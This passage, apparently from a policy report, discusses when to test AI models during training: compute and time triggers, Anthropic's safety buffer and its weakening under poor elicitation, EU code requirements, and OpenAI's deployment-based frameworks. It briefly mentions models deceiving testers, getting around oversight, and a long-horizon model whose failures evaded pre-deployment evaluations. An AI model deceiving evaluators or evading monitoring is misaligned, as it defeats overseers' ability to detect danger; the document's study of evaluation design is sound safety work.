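A developer can do this on copies of the checkpoint while the main run continues. The developer trains one copy briefly on ordinary pretraining text while lowering the learning rate to nearly zero, which removes the fluctuation and adds little new knowledge. A second copy gets the same training, followed by a small set of harmless questions and answers that teach it the format of the test. A copy of the step-0 checkpoint, trained the same way, serves as the control.

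The checks need not add much compute. If the copies at each check together use 1% of the compute that training has used so far, and checks come each time that compute has quadrupled, the checks add 1% × (1 + ¼ + 1⁄16 + …), or about 1.3%, to the compute for the whole run.

Fine-tuning makes more sense for measuring abilities than dispositions. A few thousand helpful answers may teach a model to behave helpfully, so its measured disposition would partly reflect those answers. Fine-tuning separate copies on two sets of answers with different styles and values would help, because a tendency that appears in both copies is more likely to come from the checkpoint. An SAE or circuit analysis of a fine-tuned copy describes that copy, so the developer would have to confirm the finding on the original weights.

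### Anthropic's move away from compute triggers

AI companies have scheduled tests during training mainly to catch dangerous abilities in time. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that developers typically plan evaluations during training and both before and after deployment.

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to testing models every three months and each time effective compute quadrupled, including in the middle of a run. Effective compute is roughly the computation a model would have required without improvements in training methods, and Anthropic proposed tracking it through measures such as loss. In a run with ten times the effective compute of the last model tested, the first test under the compute rule would come at about 40% of the total. That rule would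 not require a test early in the run, when many tools are uninformative, although Anthropic did not give this as a reason.

The policy also included a safety buffer. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at effective compute D. Anthropic aimed for tests that would trigger at D/6. A checkpoint just below that level would not trigger them, but the next check would come by 4D/6, or 67% of the way to danger. Now suppose that poor elicitation delays the trigger by a factor u. The next check could then come as late as

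4uD / 6,

which is beyond D if u is greater than 1.5. The buffer therefore depended on elicitation, and an unfinished model that looked much weaker than it was could use it up.

Anthropic later found this schedule hard to follow well. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of evaluations finished three days late and that some lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. It also lacked methods to predict the size of the buffer with confidence. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed sixfold buffer, but kept the fourfold compute trigger. It explained that testing every three months had pushed teams to prioritize frequency over more thorough tests and better methods.

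Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced that timetable with Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models and some that Anthropic uses only internally. Version 3.4, from July 2026, keeps this interval. It also requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly. The timing rules no longer include a compute trigger, so an undeployed checkpoint would not by itself prompt a public analysis, though Anthropic can still test it for its own purposes.

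### European rules and practice at OpenAI

In the European Union, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet part of their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires signatories to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. Signatories choose the trigger points, which can depend on time, training compute, stage of development or access to the model, and must justify them. They must also complete a full assessment at least before placing the model on the market.

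For the full assessment, developers must use state-of-the-art elicitation methods, which can include fine-tuning, to avoid underestimating the model and to reduce the risk that it deceives the testers. Evaluators must also have adequate access to the model, including to its activations where appropriate. The lighter evaluations need not follow these rules. This makes frequent testing more practical, but a test without strong elicitation is most likely to miss an ability in an unfinished model. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example of how a developer could comply, sets trigger points throughout development and requires state-of-the-art elicitation in its general approach to evaluation.

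The AI Act also uses compute to decide which models are subject to these obligations. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, Pythia-6.9B took about 1.2 × 10²², about 800 times less. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) argues that such thresholds should trigger further scrutiny but not determine by themselves which rules apply to a model. This seems right for oversight tools too, since compute can indicate when to test a probe but not whether it works.

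OpenAI's formal assessments also depend mainly on deployment. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal deployments where a model might get around oversight. In August 2026, OpenAI went further during training, requiring its strictest security safeguards for training and evaluation involving its Astra models because it had determined that they might have critical cyber capabilities. It also said its monitoring focused especially on internal deployments and on reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models, which it considered the highest-risk work.

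That month OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company was using smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess model behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Starting with small runs is sensible, but it relies on their findings carrying over to a large one.

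*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The original evaluations may have been valid for the behaviour they covered, but they did not predict how the model would act over longer periods.

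### What each trigger tracks

| Rule or practice | What prompts a check or restriction | What the trigger tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 (superseded) | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months | Compute and time, as proxies for danger |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months, or deployment of a significantly riskier model | Time, deployment and danger |
| European Commission, lighter evaluations | Points that the developer chooses and justifies | Often compute, time or stage of development |
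| European Commission, full assessment | Placing the model on the market, or certain later changes | Deployment and danger |
| OpenAI, May 2026 framework | External deployment and some internal deployment | Deployment |
| OpenAI, August 2026 safeguards | Possible critical cyber capability | Danger |

None of these triggers depends on whether a tool gives valid results at that checkpoint. The closest is one of Anthropic's plans for models that could automate AI research, which includes interpretability and adversarial testing of its own auditing methods. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that better automated evaluations and training metrics could identify concerning models before developers run a full assessment. Such metrics would still need a null comparison.

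The European code lets signatories choose their own triggers, so a developer could add one based on validity. The developer could schedule a tool's first official run for the checkpoint at which the tool's score separates from both null models and the model passes the matching ability test. Until then, the developer would record a negative result as "not yet testable" instead of "safe". The compute and deployment triggers would stay in place, since a model can become dangerous before any tool can validly test it.
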